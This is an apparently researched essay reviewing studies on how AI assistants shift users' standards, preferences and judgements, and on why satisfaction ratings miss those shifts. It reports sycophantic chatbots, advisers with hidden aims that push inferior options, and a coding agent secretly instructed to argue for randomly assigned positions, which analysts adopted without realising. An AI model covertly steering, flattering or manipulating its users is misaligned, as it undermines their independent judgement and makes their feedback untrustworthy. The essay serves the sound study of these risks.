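Arena chose which models voters saw, which allowed a better test of whether seeing good AI raises people's standards. Voters who had just seen a stronger model were no more likely to reject the next pair. This is compatible with adaptation-level theory, since one more example barely shifts an average built up over months, but the evidence for the theory remains circumstantial. The average quality of Arena's models rose almost linearly, so anything else that grew steadily over the same months, such as press coverage of AI, would fit the data about as well. Chen and colleagues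 propose a more conclusive experiment that would give some people stronger AI and others weaker AI for similar tasks, then have everyone rate the same saved answers.

### How a flat rating can hide progress

A model from the August 2024 contests on the site would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes, including those on new models, in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so that share alone doesn't show that the models improved.

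The two trends had roughly cancelled out. By August 2024, voters were 17.8 percentage points more likely to reject both answers in a given pair than they had been in May 2023. Subtracting that from the 20.6% rejection rate suggests that, by the standards of May 2023, voters would have rejected both answers only about 3% of the time. This is a very rough estimate, since standards need not have risen equally for every pair and the last week of data was unusual. But it gives some idea of how much answers can improve while their ratings stay flat. Psychologists call this pattern a hedonic treadmill, in which better experiences raise people's reference point, so they end up about as satisfied as before.

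If a company's ratings stay level for a year, its assistant may still have improved while its users came to expect more. For any one assistant, most of a market-wide rise in expectations would be natural shift, because users' expectations would have risen without that assistant.

The Arena study can't show how much one assistant changes its own user, because its voters compared pairs of anonymous models, usually for a single exchange, and the researchers had no record of what else those voters used. The study also covered only preferences about AI answers, not other preferences such as what people want from human company. The data end in August 2024, and models have improved greatly since then, so standards may have kept rising or levelled off.

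### Using unchanged models as a yardstick

Because the drift was similar across models, Chen and colleagues could estimate it from one set of models and remove it from another. They did this for each fixed model with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. They estimated how much harsher voters had become each month using all the fixed pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted that amount from the model's votes.

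Suppose the rejection rate for an unchanged assistant rises from 15% to 25% over six months, while the rate for the reference pairs rises by 8 points. The general drift accounts for 8 of the 10 points, leaving 2 for the company to explain.

Eighteen models had enough votes for the test. Before the correction, seventeen of them seemed to be getting significantly worse, and rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend in rejections, and one had a significant downward trend.

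A correction based on reference models removes only the changes in standards that the product's users share with the people who judge those models. If an assistant changed its own users' standards but the general public judged the reference models, the corrected result would still include that change, mixed with any real change in the service. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the corrected and uncorrected figures, because a measure of current satisfaction should reflect any real growth in people's needs.

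### When the system sets the expectation

Arena hid the models' names, but most people know which assistant they are using and have some expectation of how good it should be. A product can also set that expectation. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences*, tested this on recommender systems. In one experiment, everyone watched the same episode of a little-known comedy. Beforehand, some viewers read a made-up prediction from the system that they would rate it 4.5 out of 5, and others read a made-up prediction of 1.5. The first group rated the episode 3.48 on average, and the second group rated it 2.78.

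The effect was not significantly different when viewers saw the number after the episode but before giving their own rating. The number must have affected how they chose a rating, whether or not it also affected how they watched. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 and was no longer significant, so people gave some weight to how reliable the system seemed. In a later experiment with jokes, each point the researchers added to the displayed prediction raised people's own ratings by about a third of a point.

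The simplest form of expectation-confirmation theory predicts the opposite, since an average comedy should have disappointed viewers who expected a 4.5. *Expectation Confirmation Theory* describes a fuller version that allows for both effects. When a product is hard to evaluate, people may rely on their expectation to judge it instead of comparing the product against that expectation. Many AI answers are hard to evaluate, especially for users who asked because they didn't know the answer. An assistant that calls its answer thorough might therefore raise the user's rating of it, though the experiments with comedies and jokes didn't test that.

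Ratings pulled towards a displayed number are also harder to repair than the Arena votes. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found them very difficult to correct afterwards, most likely because the pull differs so much between users and items. It recommends preventing the bias when people give their ratings, and found that some screen designs prevented it better than others.

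Evidence from chatbots is more recent but less direct. In *Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025), 450 people used ChatGPT to research a decision, such as how to rank three diets. After each reply, they marked whether it exceeded, met or fell short of their expectations. Frequent users were more likely to say that replies met or exceeded their expectations. The median score was 2.4 out of 3 for people who had used ChatGPT occasionally or never, 2.5 for regular users and 2.6 for those who used it daily or almost daily. Low expectations don't readily explain the higher scores, because more frequent users had expected slightly more of ChatGPT on some kinds of task before the chat.

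Using ChatGPT may have taught these people what to expect from it, in which case the assistant shaped the standard they judge it by. But people who liked its replies from the start were also more likely to become frequent users. And while the voters on Arena judged the same answers, these people wrote different prompts from everyone else and may have got better replies. A single session can't separate these explanations. That would take a study that assigns people to use an assistant and follows them over time.

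## Do weeks of use change what people want from an assistant and from other people?

Randomised trials published since late 2025 suggest that a few weeks of conversation with an AI can make people more inclined to take personal matters to one, and slightly less inclined to take them to other people. Participants talked to one assistant for between five days and four weeks, whereas the voters on Chatbot Arena, whose standards rose over fifteen months, talked to anonymous models for a few minutes at a time. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of the assistant or a topic, which makes it easier to tell what caused a change. It's still hard to tell whether people's tastes changed or they found out what AI can do.

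### A month of personal conversations

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial run with OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some received daily prompts about personal matters, some about non-personal ones, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. Before and after the month, all participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a human or both.

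| Daily topic | Chose AI, before → after | Chose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| **Open-ended** | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| **Non-personal** | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day for a month, and its answers hardly changed, so getting used to the product wasn't enough to change them. The personal group's figure rose, while the non-personal group's fell slightly. The difference between the two changes, 12.8 percentage points, is a rough estimate of how much the personal conversations shifted people's answers.

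The estimate is rough because the groups' preferences differed from the start. Before the first conversation, 31.6% of the personal group already chose AI, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large if each group had about 330 people. A likelier explanation is that different kinds of people dropped out of each group. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 stayed in the analysis, and those who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been quicker to quit when the daily prompts asked them to confide in one. After adjusting for starting preferences, Shi and colleagues still found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the other group. That adjustment can't remove every difference between people who stay and people who leave. The trial also recorded only what people said they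 would do, so it's unknown whether they confided less in their friends.

A British trial with far fewer dropouts had a similar result. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 adults signed up to talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% finished. Half discussed their emotional lives and half debated government policy. At the end, the emotional group rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 7.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than the policy group did, after adjusting for each person's answers at the start. Among 1,506 other people who had only one session, the topic made no significant difference a month later.

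### Learning or a change of taste?

Suppose Ruth, the novelist, is deciding whether to take her next chapter to a writing group or to the assistant. She expects the group to score 7 for candour and 4 for reassurance, and the assistant to score 4 and 8. With her original weights of 0.7 for candour and 0.3 for reassurance, the group scores 6.1 overall and the assistant 5.2, so she chooses the group.

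A month later she chooses the assistant. She may have discovered that it is more candid than she thought and raised its candour score from 4 to 6, which brings its total to 6.6. Or she may still give it a 4 for candour but now weight candour and reassurance equally, which lowers the group's total to 5.5 and raises the assistant's to 6.0. Her preferences have changed only in the second case, but a survey that asks only which she would choose gets the same answer in both.

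None of these trials fully separates the two. Two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues come closest, because they measured people's beliefs about AI and about human listeners before and after a conversation. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with a stranger. The researchers then assigned them to an AI or a stranger largely at random, regardless of their preference, and they exchanged messages for five minutes. The analysis covered 944 people.

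After talking to an AI, people rated the emotional support AI gives 1.07 points above their expectations on a 7-point scale. People who had asked for a human ended up rating AI about as highly as the others had at the start. For their next conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

This looks mostly like learning, since five minutes is a short time to acquire a new taste but long enough to find out that a chatbot listens better than expected. Before the conversation, beliefs about emotional support were also the strongest predictor of whom people chose. People who talked to a stranger learned something too, as they found strangers much less judgemental than they had expected.

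The experiments can't rule out that participants' tastes also changed. Before the conversation, participants rated how important each quality of a listener was to them. Asking them again afterwards would have shown whether those priorities had changed, as Ruth's did in the second case.

In the same experiments, people who had asked for an AI and got one enjoyed the conversation more than people who had asked for a human and got an AI, although an automated comparison found the AI's replies equally empathic in both groups. Since use makes people more likely to choose AI, satisfaction ratings could rise over time even if the replies don't improve. This is a conjecture, because the researchers didn't assign people's initial preferences, and those who wanted an AI may have differed in other ways.

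### The standard for other people

An assistant can also affect how satisfied its users are with other people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested this with sycophancy, the habit of affirming a user's views whether or not they merit it. The study had 1,364 participants, and those in the AI groups had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. One version of the assistant took the user's side, a neutral version gave several perspectives, and a challenging version argued back. A fourth group used no AI.

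Each week, participants in the AI groups rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. They generally preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. This effect is small (d = 0.19, in standard deviations). A randomly chosen user of the sycophantic assistant would have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 55% of the time.

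The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks, so the trial doesn't show an attachment that kept building. It also lacks a good baseline, because the opening survey asked about seeking advice from "an AI chatbot" in general, while the weekly ones asked about the particular assistant each person was using. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore left the opening answers out of their main analysis, though including them gave an equivalent result. The trial establishes that the two versions had different effects, but not how much any one person changed.

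Participants with the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people, and they felt about as well understood by them as the neutral group did. But they felt better understood by other people than by the AI by only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group. This smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

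One possible explanation is that the assistant raised the standard people hold others to. If a chatbot seems to understand someone at once, a friend who needs the whole story explained may seem disappointing, even though the friend is no worse than before. Adaptation-level theory describes this kind of comparison for products, and here people would be comparing their friends with a chatbot. A single-session experiment with 592 people is consistent with this explanation. After talking to the sycophantic version, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18), and they felt less need to talk about it further (d = 0.26).

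But the researchers didn't measure the standard itself or control how well understood each person felt, so the 41% is only a correlation that fits the explanation. It is also somewhat unclear which group changed. The group without AI completed only the first and last surveys, so it has no weekly figures to compare with the others. Part of the 0.19-point difference could come from the neutral version making people more content with their friends.

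A five-day trial at Google DeepMind found a related change in where people were comfortable seeking advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The chatbot had no information about people in the first group, summaries of earlier conversations for the second, and profiles drawn from a long questionnaire for the third. Over the week, the first two groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The third group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The researchers suggest that a chatbot reciting questionnaire answers seems too much like a machine to replace a friend, but they didn't test that explanation.

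### Wanting it more while enjoying it less

Research on addiction distinguishes "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler can want the next bet while enjoying betting less and less. If people only learned that an assistant was good company, they should want more of it because they enjoyed it more. Kirk and colleagues looked for cases where wanting and liking diverged.

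The researchers made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The coldest version was formal and distant. The warmest joked, talked about its supposed feelings and showed an interest in being close to the user. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version and compared the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions had lost about 3 points as their novelty wore off, and the cold ones had gained slightly more than that.

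Wanting went the other way. The main measure was how sad people felt each week that their conversations had finished. It rose in every group and rose faster with warmer versions. People with warm versions also ended up 5.8 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, allowing for their answers at the start. (Some of that gap may come from cold versions putting people off the idea.)

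Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, and most of its rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the assistant. A behavioural test gives the sadness finding some support. At the end of the study, people could leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were twice as high for people in the month-long study as for people who had met the AI only once. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single session, so the comparison can't prove that repeated use caused the difference.

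They also traced liking and wanting for each participant:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting did not rise** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers worry about the 23.0% of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less. This is a sizeable minority, but the table also shows that wanting and liking tended to move together. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% would have shown this pattern by chance. The comparison between versions is stronger evidence for the researchers' concern. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the warm version also came with emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

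This trial is harder to explain by learning alone than the others. People didn't find the warm versions any more helpful than the cold ones, at the start or later. Those who discussed emotional topics rated the AI 4.3 points less helpful than those who debated policy, and the difference grew over the month, yet they were more interested in AI companionship afterwards. If they had simply discovered a useful service, they should have rated it as more useful. The result favours a change in what people wanted but doesn't prove one, because they could have learned something the helpfulness question didn't measure, such as how pleasant it is to have company at any hour.

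The trials disagree about whether people feel more understood over time. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, feeling understood was the only measure taken after each session that rose over the three weeks, and it rose fastest with the sycophantic version. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, a weekly measure that combined feeling understood with feeling connected fell, and it fell faster with the warmer versions. The trials also used different models and topics. A model that claims to have feelings may lose credibility over a month while one that agrees with its user does not, but no trial has compared the two directly.

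Short tests miss these changes. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had a brief exchange with each of the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with a third if choices had been evenly split. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The participants hadn't had weeks to change, so the result shows a preference they already had. A company that trains on choices like these would favour whichever version users like most at first, and in the British trial that version's lead later shrank by 62%.

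### Repetition and personalisation

The trials give little support for the idea that an assistant changes people more if it remembers them. In the DeepMind study, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and useful. Each rating rose by roughly 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth, and neither kind of personalisation made a significant difference to the rise. In the British trial, access to earlier conversations had no effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the AI. People in the sycophancy trial felt increasingly understood by the assistant even though it kept no memory between sessions.

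Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure was the main cause of the changes in their study. That is plausible, but every participant in their analysis had five sessions, so there was no group without exposure for comparison. The ratings could also have changed because participants answered the same questions every evening, or because each day had a different topic. The analysis left out people who missed a session, and they may have been the ones who didn't like the chatbot.

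The rise in perceived usefulness would be expected if people were learning, or if the conversations improved as they learned to use the chatbot. The study also found a change closer to a shift in standards. After five days, people were more willing to say that it is acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot (up 0.47 points) and to tell it intimate things (up 0.74). These questions were about what is acceptable for people in general, so the answers needn't depend on how useful anyone had found this chatbot. Still, a person who had worried that such conversations would be unpleasant, and found that they weren't, might drop the objection without any change in what she values.

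Personalisation had some effects, not all of them expected. People with either personalised version were less ready to accept the chatbot's advice on the first day, and at the end of the week they endorsed seeking advice from chatbots less strongly than the group whose chatbot had no information about them. Five days may be too short to show the main risk of personalisation, which is that an assistant that has information about a person's tastes could keep giving her more of what she already likes.

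### Narrower choices or narrower tastes?

That worry reached a wide audience in June 2026 through CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*. In the article, Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School argued that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences" and so steers people towards conventional choices. The article is based on *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), which studied what happens when an AI agent chooses on someone's behalf. The study found two separate effects that the short version of the claim treats as one.

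The first of the paper's two studies used old Facebook data from 1,000 people. GPT-4o chose repeatedly between two pages that a person already followed, and the researchers compared its picks with random choices from the same pairs. With no information about the person, GPT-4o favoured the more popular page (d = 0.21). With a description of the person, it did so much less (d = 0.08), but its picks covered a narrower range of topics.

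The second study let 348 people choose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and gave the same lists to AI agents. The agent without personal information heavily favoured popular titles, though its selections were more varied than people's own. The personalised agent's choices were less popular than people's own. They were spread just as evenly across categories, but the titles were more alike by an automated measure of similarity. This narrowing was stronger when the agent picked one item at a time and when it could see what the person had already chosen in the same category, which is how a shopping or streaming agent might well work.

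These findings are about the agents' choices. The researchers didn't test whether people's own tastes narrowed after a few months of using an agent. The closest they came was letting ChatGPT decide the order in which some participants saw the 150 titles. This made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were, so people who could still see every title and decide for themselves mostly chose as they would have anyway.

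A person's taste could still change if the agent makes the decision and the person sees only the result. Someone whose agent never books a foreign film has fewer chances to find out that she likes them, and her later requests may then give the agent even less reason to try one. Her taste might seem to have narrowed when it had only gone untested. To distinguish a change in taste from a lack of exposure, a trial would have to assign people to use such an agent for months, then take it away, show them the full range again, and see what they chose after trying some of it.

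## Do people notice when an assistant has changed their judgement, and do their ratings show it?

An assistant's influence is harder to notice when it helps someone make a decision than when it makes the decision for them. In experiments published in 2026, people who made decisions with an AI's help often adopted its view without mentioning the AI. Their ratings of the AI were also a poor guide to how much it had influenced them.

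### Positions set by a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026, is the most direct test. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The three researchers work at Anthropic or belong to its fellows programme.

The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advice service. Each analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend whether to roll it out or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted a rise of about 3 to 4% but hadn't defined productivity, which left the analysts with four decisions, each with two defensible options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes such decisions as resting on an expert's experience and values,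 so they draw on her standard of judgement as well as her technical skill.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. It could not falsify data, and it could change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts knew nothing about the coin. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光* (2026), gives the results for each decision:

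| Decision | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure of productivity** | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| **Weight of each farm** | All farms equal, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| **Method of comparison** | Changes over time, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| **Farms covered** | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

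Overall, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers' main estimate was a flip rate of 72 percentage points, which is the share of analysts who chose an option when the agent favoured it minus the share who chose it when the agent favoured the other one. This is consistent with the 86% figure. If the agent's leaning determines 72 of every 100 choices, the other 28 would be the same whichever option it favoured. The coin flip that set the agent's leaning would match half of those 28 by chance, which gives 72 + 14 = 86.

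Many of the analysts had no view for the agent to change. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

But the agent also swayed people who already had a preference. In the 38 cases where an analyst stated a preference first, 60% switched when the agent disagreed and 6% switched when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. When the agent challenged the plan on two points, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

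### The weaker result for the final recommendation

A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent favoured a rollout or discontinuing the service. The agent had less influence on this recommendation. 新智元 reports that 54% of analysts recommended a rollout when the agent favoured one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuation. The registered estimate of the difference was 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's leaning also made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend something at odds with their own estimate, but the evidence for this was weaker still (p = 0.110).

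The agent still influenced the decision that mattered most, the recommendation, through the four decisions before it. By the time the analysts made the recommendation, they had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so they had little left to decide. If the service raised yield per hectare by 5% but yield per unit of cost by only 2%, for example, choosing the measure would more or less determine the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue from the agent's randomly assigned leanings on the four earlier decisions alone. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time.

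The researchers registered their plan of analysis only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing a flattering analysis after seeing the data, so registering late gives less protection. But it's hard to see how any choice of analysis could have produced a 72-point effect. The timing would matter more if the researchers had claimed the borderline result as a success, but they didn't.

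### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts explained in writing why they had chosen each option over the alternative. They couldn't look back at their conversations with the agent. Of the 50, 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered what they had decided mostly accurately.

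Analysts who followed the agent on all four decisions were also about as confident as those who departed from it at least once. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (would stake their professional reputation on the answer), the two groups rated their confidence at 71 and 73 on average.

The 15% figure shows that a reader of the analysts' explanations would not find out about the agent's role, which is a problem for anyone who has to check the work. It doesn't show that the analysts were unaware of that role. The survey asked why they chose one option over another, and someone convinced by an argument will naturally answer with the argument. The researchers leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

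Asking about ownership comes closer to measuring awareness, but the question has no clearly right answer when a person and an agent have produced something together. A different coin flip would probably have led the analysts to a different choice, which they would have defended with different arguments. They could not have known this, because none of them could see what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way.

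People misjudge influences of this sort even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the agents' valuations as strongly as the students', although the agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and attributed their valuations to the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

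The analysts' expertise doesn't seem to have protected them either. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), none of experience, education, self-rated skill or trust in AI reliably changed how far they followed the agent, although a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, a commentary on the trial, Turner (2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

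### Was it unreasonable to defer?

An analyst might reply that she did nothing wrong. She knew the statistical methods but was new to farming, both ways of weighting the farms were respectable, and the agent seemed competent, so she saw no reason to spend twenty minutes agonising over the choice.

The trial gives this reply some support. Of eleven other analysts who did the task without AI, six (55%) made serious errors of method or coding, compared with three of the 50 (6%) who used the agent. The unaided analysts took a median of 90 minutes, against 65 for those with the agent. But 新智元 reports that these eleven had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits. The comparison is too small and too loosely controlled to show how much the agent helped, though a gap that wide is unlikely to be pure luck.

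It also measures a different kind of competence. An agent that writes correct code has earned some trust in its code, but not the right to decide whether a cooperative should care about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost. In this trial, the agent's opinion on that question was no more informative than a coin flip, and the analysts had no way to tell. If they assumed that a capable agent's preferences usually carry some information, that would have been a fair assumption about most colleagues.

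Deferring to the agent may do very little harm in a single analysis, but the harm builds up when many people defer to the same agent. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned position, it settled on the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. If a hundred teams each followed its advice, their results would agree, and a reader could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus. People who commission an analysis also tend to treat the analyst's signature as evidence that the analyst has made up her own mind.

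### Decisions that move while ratings stay put

A company that runs an assistant sees its users' ratings but rarely sees what they would have decided without the assistant. In September 2026, two experiments measured both how people's decisions changed and what they thought of the AI.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and each came with a case for and a case against. No order was objectively correct, and people's first rankings included all six possible orders. Participants then discussed the ranking with an AI that argued for an order assigned in advance, and afterwards they ranked the companies again.

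The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation separately. In one, the AI matched its speaking style to the participant's personality. In the other, it used the participant's demographic details and values to choose what to emphasise, but kept the recommendation, the evidence and the course of the argument the same. For example, it might emphasise a company's stability to an investor who cared most about security.

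Matching the manner of speaking had no reliable effect on decisions, but tailoring the argument raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% (42 of 120) to 59.2% (71 of 120). It also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's recommendation (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38 times).

Participants rated the AI on seven measures, including the quality of its replies, how correct and trustworthy it was, and whether they would return to it. Neither form of personalisation detectably changed any of these ratings. The study was too small to rule out small differences, but a company watching these scores would have had no reason to think that one version was influencing its users much more than another.

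However, participants who received tailored arguments said they felt more influenced, and they were right. This qualifies Turner's point about self-reports, since answers to a direct question about influence showed a difference that seven ordinary ratings did not. Feeling influenced didn't make participants think worse of the AI, and perhaps there was no reason it should. If all the rankings are defensible, an adviser who persuades you to switch from one to another hasn't done you any obvious harm.

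People whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved more towards it than others did, even though they judged its advice less correct. In an exploratory analysis, Rahman and colleagues also found signs that people with less investment expertise were easier to sway.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment that tested what happens when an AI steers people towards a worse option. Sabour, Liu and colleagues published the experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers had designed one of them to be the best. Some AI advisers were neutral. Others secretly aimed to promote an inferior option, and some of these also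 used established techniques of influence.

The advisers with a hidden aim raised the share of people who preferred the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Between 79% and 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful in the financial decisions, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. In the emotional decisions, 76% to 87% called them helpful, compared with 87% for the neutral adviser.

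The ratings did fall, particularly where money was involved. A drop of 11 to 19 points from near-universal approval is informative if there is a neutral adviser to compare with, but a company that saw only the 79% would probably be pleased with it.

People may also fail to notice a worse result when their judgement hasn't changed. The Decoder reports on an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents made deals for people. Those with a weaker model, Haiku, got clearly worse prices than those with a stronger one, Opus, but rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05. Of 28 people who had used both, 11 preferred the run with the weaker agent. They had no record of the deal the better agent would have made, so a poor price could have seemed fair.

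### Replies that distort and please

Some kinds of influence raise ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't authentically hers, or act in ways that didn't fit her values. Examples include an assistant that confirms a user's belief that others are persecuting her, judges the character of someone it has never met, or writes a whole message to a partner that the user seems to send unaltered.

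Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people talked about relationships and lifestyle. Conversations with more potential for such cases received higher approval ratings.

In its summary of the research, Anthropic reports that approval fell below the usual level when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted on a distorted value judgement or in a way that didn't fit their values. But people who had adopted false beliefs, and seemed to have acted on them, still rated their conversations favourably.

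The exception makes sense if users rate the assistant by a standard that the conversation has changed. A woman who sends her sister a harsh message written by the assistant may regret it when she sees her sister's reaction, which gives her a reason to rate the assistant lower. A man who has come to believe that his neighbours are watching him may take whatever happens next as further proof, so he has no reason to blame the assistant for agreeing with him.

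That reading goes beyond the data. Only some users ever rate a conversation, and the researchers could see what people did afterwards only when those people came back and talked about it. Those who return may often be the ones for whom things went badly, which would exaggerate the fall in approval. The study also compared different conversations, so it can't show that the distortion caused the higher ratings. People who want an ally may both seek out validation and reward it.

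*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to try to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies higher in quality, trusted the AI more, and were more willing to use it again.

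The same treatment caused both the change in judgement and the better rating, so it isn't certain that the first led to the second. Someone may give a high score just because she enjoys hearing that she is right, whether or not it changes her view of the quarrel. Either way, a company that chose between the two versions by their scores would pick the one that left its users less inclined to apologise. The measured change was also in people's intentions immediately after the conversation, and intentions formed in anger often don't last.

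### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Other evidence suggests that people are harder to persuade than this implies. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

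If we picked one person at random from the covert group and one whom no chatbot had tried to persuade, the person from the covert group would be closer to the chatbot's side about 51% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. For someone from the open-conversation group, the figure would be about 60%.

This result is some evidence against the fear that assistants will slowly and secretly change their users' opinions. The trial was long, had a large sample, and tested roughly what people worry about.

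The other null result comes from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026). Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how much of it they would keep and how much would go to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with an AI and some with another participant. They liked the AI's advice better than the human's, but neither changed how they divided the money.

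In the investment study, the AI changed people's decisions without changing how they rated it. In the donation study, people preferred the AI, but it didn't influence them. These results rule out using people's approval of an AI to tell whether it influenced them.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation must be that people have firm opinions about politics and charity and none about how to weight farms. Most people have some idea of what they'd do with £97, whereas the analysts often saw the agent's answer almost as soon as they saw the question. But firm opinions alone can't explain why the covert chatbot persuaded people so little, because one open conversation moved opinion on the same policy about ten times as far.

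The chatbot may have had few chances to change users' views, because it argued only when the policy came up and people mostly use assistants for other things. If a tenth of the users raised the subject often enough to move by the full 0.36, and the rest never mentioned it, the average shift would be 0.036, almost exactly what the trial found. The average would be the same if everyone moved very slightly, so this arithmetic shows only that a tiny average is compatible with a large effect on a few people.

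An assistant can flatter users on any topic. One that leans towards reassurance can reassure Ruth in every reply about her novel, and in every conversation about a quarrel or a bad day. If the number of occasions matters this much, the covert trial is reassuring about a hidden political agenda but is weaker evidence about habits of tone, which in other trials changed what people wanted within weeks.

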